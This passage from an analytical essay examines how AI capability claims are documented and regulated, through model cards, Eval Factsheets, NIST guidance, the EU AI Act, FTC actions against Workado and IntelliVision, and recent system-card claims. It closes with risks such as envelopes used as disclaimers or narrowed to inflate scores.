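The tension also seems to come more from cost than from logic. GDPval is broader and more realistic than a school mathematics test, but it took a lot of professionals' time and still left out conversations with colleagues. Making a test more like real work makes it more expensive, so a fixed budget buys either a few realistic settings or many artificial ones. If customers run the realistic tests themselves, with their own rules and tools written by specialists, a developer can spend its budget on breadth.

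## What documentation rules and consumer law already require

An airline could test a chatbot against the airline's refund policy, as Saxon and colleagues recommend, but most customers have to rely on what the developer publishes. Voluntary schemes and a few laws already cover some of this information. Together they call for nearly every part of a full capability claim, but none calls for every part.

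### Model cards and factsheets

The oldest of these schemes is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The developer lists intended and out-of-scope uses, reports results separately for different groups of people, and names factors that could affect performance, such as camera type or lighting. The developer of a face detector might warn that it works poorly in dim light, much as an ODD might exclude driving at night.

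Listing intended uses suits a model that does one job, but the developer of a model that writes, translates and programs could list almost anything.

Model cards also contain little about the tests behind the scores. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, propose a separate document for each test, with 27 questions in five groups:

- who made the test, when and for what purpose
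- which capabilities it measures, and what kinds of input and output it uses
- where the data come from and how much there is
- who or what judges the answers, by what steps, and how much access to the model this takes
- how the test's makers validated it, what they compared scores with, how stable the results are and what limitations they know of

The last item is the closest to an operating envelope. The researchers' sample factsheet for HumanEval, a 2021 programming test, says the test is limited because it uses only Python, has only 164 problems and includes no system design. The factsheet also rules out using the test to judge the quality of production code, and notes that prompt format can shift results by 10%. A reader who sees a high HumanEval score next to the claim "writes production code" can learn from the factsheet that the test doesn't support the claim.

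A completed documentation form can still contain errors. The sample factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists the test's size as 80 questions but also describes it as a continuous arena with periodic updates. That description seems to fit Chatbot Arena, a different test that the same factsheet names as a similar benchmark.

A factsheet describes a test, so developers of different models can all refer to the same factsheet. Each developer still has to report the details of its own run, such as which harness it used and how many attempts it allowed.

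Developers also choose which tests to report. *Evaluation Cards*, a proposal for presenting results in a common format, covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These results cover at most about 2.8% of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Many of the missing pairings would be pointless, such as a text-only model on an image test, but according to the paper, developers also report inconsistent sets of evaluations.

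### Official guidance on testing

NIST has drafted a voluntary guide for organisations that test language models and agents, and asked for comments by the end of March 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks to fit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond the intended scope.

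NIST's companion publication on statistics, *New Report*, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may mix up different meanings of performance. For example, suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Its score on those questions is exactly 80%, but its success rate on new questions of the same kind, which capability claims are nearly always about, could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

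The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state the scope and acknowledge what they have left out before they begin testing. If they adjust prompts to get better results, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. When software grades the answers, they should compare its grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

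The Network does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves tests of agents to other documents, although it thinks many of its practices apply to them too. Tools, budgets and task length matter most for agents, so an evaluator has to look elsewhere for advice on those parts of an envelope.

### Two kinds of rule in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates some AI systems by what they are for and some AI models by what they can do.

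Under the EU AI Act, systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing can count as high-risk. The Act ties its rules for them to their "intended purpose", which it defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Advertisements and sales statements help define that purpose, along with the instructions and technical documentation. A provider that advertises software for all job applications can't easily argue later that it meant only applications in English.

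The instructions for a high-risk system will have to include much of what an envelope contains, but these duties don't apply yet. The provider will have to state the expected accuracy, the metric used, and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, it will also have to specify the input data and give results for particular groups of people.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by selling a broad model as a narrow one.

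The Act sets no test for significant generality. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only a presumption, and a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took ten times that many calculations.

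The figure is much easier to check than the ability tests that Burden and colleagues tried for the Joint Research Centre, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it doesn't show which tasks a model does well.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document the tasks it is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can be part of, and the type and format of its inputs and outputs. Where relevant, the provider must also tell companies that build on the model the maximum size of its inputs. Providers of the largest models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must describe their evaluations and the results. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that the code requires evaluations of systemic-risk models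 to demonstrate that their results would hold in real conditions.

Here is how the schemes compare with the eight parts of the billing assistant's claim:

| Part of the claim | Model cards | Eval Factsheets | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and harness | Model and version | Access the test requires | Version, hardware needed | Design, versions of related software |
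| Task family | Intended and out-of-scope uses | Capabilities tested | Intended purpose | Tasks the model is meant to perform |
| Task distribution | Test data and reasons for choosing them | Source and size of the data | Representative test data | Not required |
| Languages and inputs | Factors such as lighting | Types of input and output | Specifications for input data | Type, format and maximum size |
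| Budget | Not requested | Maximum length of output | Computing resources needed | Not required |
| Success criterion | Measures of performance | Judge and scoring steps | Measure of accuracy | Criteria and measures, for the largest models |
| Reliability threshold | Not requested | Stability of results, no threshold | Expected accuracy | Not required |
| Reference population | Not requested | Human scores, if available | Not required | Not required |

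Eval Factsheets have an entry in every row, but they describe tests and set no reliability threshold for a model. The AI Act column for high-risk systems is fuller than the one for general-purpose models, because the provider of a high-risk system has to name a purpose first. The documents for general-purpose models are also mostly for regulators and companies that build on the models, so an ordinary customer may never see them.

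### Two advertising claims that went too far

Consumer law has no list of fields to complete. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose advertising is deceptive, which includes claims about performance that the company has no good evidence for. It has applied this rule to two AI products whose makers promised more than they could support:

| | Workado | IntelliVision |
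|---|---|---|
| Product | Detector of AI-written text | Facial recognition software |
| Claim | 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard, GPT-4 and others | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market, with no racial or gender bias |
| Evidence | Tests on academic text | No adequate evidence, according to the FTC |
| Measured result | At best 74.5% accuracy on non-academic text | Not among the 100 best algorithms in NIST's tests |

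According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway made the model underlying Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published it as "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They also tested it on non-academic text and posted the results online. Workado advertised the figure for academic text to marketers and students, charging up to $49 a month, and left out the rest of what the students had published, which was close to an operating envelope for the model.

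The FTC announced that the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content was just 53%, and an official compared it to a coin toss. But according to the complaint, 53.2% was the share of AI-written non-academic texts that the detector recognised, and its best overall accuracy on a mix of human and AI texts was 74.5%. If the mix was half and half and both figures come from the same test, the detector must have recognised about 96% of the human texts as human, compared with half for a coin toss.

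On those assumptions, accuracy would be about 92% for a teacher whose students wrote nine in ten texts themselves, and about 57% for a marketing agency where AI wrote nine in ten. It would not reach 98.3% on any mix of human and AI text, so the FTC's objection doesn't depend on which mix is chosen. Because accuracy varies with the mix, neither 53% nor 74.5% is the detector's accuracy in general.

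IntelliVision compared its software with the rest of the market, so a ranking is the right kind of evidence for its claim. *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, quotes the FTC's allegation that the software was not among the 100 best algorithms that NIST had tested by December 2023. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them.

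Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Each settlement requires proper evidence for future claims. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that Workado's evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The timeliness requirement could work like the expiry rule in the coding agent's envelope, since a test of last year's model may be out of date.

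These obligations bind only the two companies, and Workado's order covers only products that detect AI content. Other companies have to infer what would satisfy the FTC. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing. The FTC has become more cautious about regulating what AI products can do, but it still pursues false statements about their capabilities, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*.

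### What current announcements state

AI developers publish system cards, long documents about a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) opens with a summary of the main findings. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one newer model. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports some of Anthropic's claims about them.

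The table shows which conditions accompany five of these claims, three from the summary of the system card and two from the newspaper:

| Claim | Tasks | Tools | Budget | Languages | Inputs | Length | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 lacks the capabilities for novel chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic calls CB-2 | Broad category | No | No | No | No | No | No |
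| Opus 5.5 is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers | Their jobs | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Opus 5.5 shows no sign that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | Broad category | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fable 5.2 built a working prototype of an operating system | Yes | Over 1,000 subagents | Eight days | No | An empty folder | No | No |
| Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled the protein shells used in gene therapy | Yes | No | No | Not relevant | No | No | 28 of 34 |

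The summary's three claims about Opus are the ones people are most likely to repeat, and all three are about what the model can't do. Claims like these need tests with the best available tools and generous budgets. A reader of the summary alone can't tell whether Anthropic ran such tests, though the missing conditions may well appear later in the system card.

Anthropic gives a little more information about two of them. It bases the weapons claim partly on weaknesses that it had found in an earlier model and that Opus 5.5 didn't improve on. For AI research, it adds that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. A doubling is a definite threshold, but it applies to AI's effect on a company, which also depends on how its staff use the model.

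Elsewhere in the same summary, Anthropic states test conditions briefly. It says it tested the model's behaviour as an agent in Claude Code, its programming tool, without the additional safeguards that customers get. For a test of covert influence campaigns, it says it used a variant with reduced safety training. It could have added similar details to the claims about weapons and hacking.

The claims about the newer model are more specific. "28 of 34" gives a success rate with its denominator, though a reader would still want to know who chose the 34 shells. The operating system is a single success, reported without the number of failed attempts or the cost, and it supports the claim that Fable 5.2 can do this at least sometimes.

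### Envelope or disclaimer

If developers start to publish envelopes, their lawyers may use them as disclaimers. A company could advertise an assistant that "does your taxes" and write in its terms of service that the assistant is only for single people with one employer. Those terms would bind customers who had seen only the advertisement.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly steer AI answers away from accuracy. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC's position is that a small, later disclosure can't cure a prominent misrepresentation, and that a disclosure must be more visible the further a product departs from what users expect. The statement doesn't cover envelopes or create new duties, but by the same reasoning the tax assistant's advertisement would be misleading despite its terms of service.

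An envelope also helps customers predict whether a tool will suit their task, which a general disclaimer doesn't. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every task, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to use the assistant for. A marketing agency could have seen from "98.3% accurate on research abstracts by people or ChatGPT" that Workado's figure wasn't about its kind of text. A limit changes what people buy if it appears beside the number, but in a footnote it mainly protects the seller.

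A second worry is that envelopes move the blame to users. When an assistant gives a bad answer, the supplier can reply that the question was outside the stated limits. The AI Act gives this worry some support. Organisations that use high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, and a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider doesn't have to give that company its documentation if it has clearly ruled out such a change.

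Still, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse outside the instructions. In driving automation, systems at Level 3 and above have to monitor their own ODD, so a manufacturer can't blame the user for a limit that the car should have detected. The same principle could apply to AI. A supplier whose harness can recognise an unsupported language should be responsible for refusing requests in that language. If only the customer can know that a limit applies, as with the second electricity meter, the supplier should at least have to ask.

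An AI system will sometimes be used outside its operational design domain without the supplier or the customer reasonably being able to notice. Defining the domain doesn't settle who should pay for the resulting losses, and a supplier will probably try to write the definition so that the customer does.

The third worry is that developers will shrink the envelope until the score looks good. This can mislead even when the developer is honest. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of 20 types of task, and its developer tests each type 50 times. Chance alone will make some types look better than others. If the developer keeps only the ten types with the highest scores, the measured success rate will be about 84%, although the agent is no better at those types than at the others.

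If the ten chosen types were tested again, the figure would return to about 80%, so developers should choose the envelope first and then measure performance on new tasks. It also helps to publish results from outside the envelope, as the students in Norway did, so that a buyer could see whether performance drops slightly at the boundary or collapses.

A narrow envelope can be honest. A company that needs software only for research abstracts might be happy with a detector that works only on them. The problem comes when someone ranks a product that scores 98% on a narrow envelope above one that scores 85% on a broad envelope. A buyer with many suppliers to choose from can avoid this by defining the envelope and asking each supplier to report results inside it.
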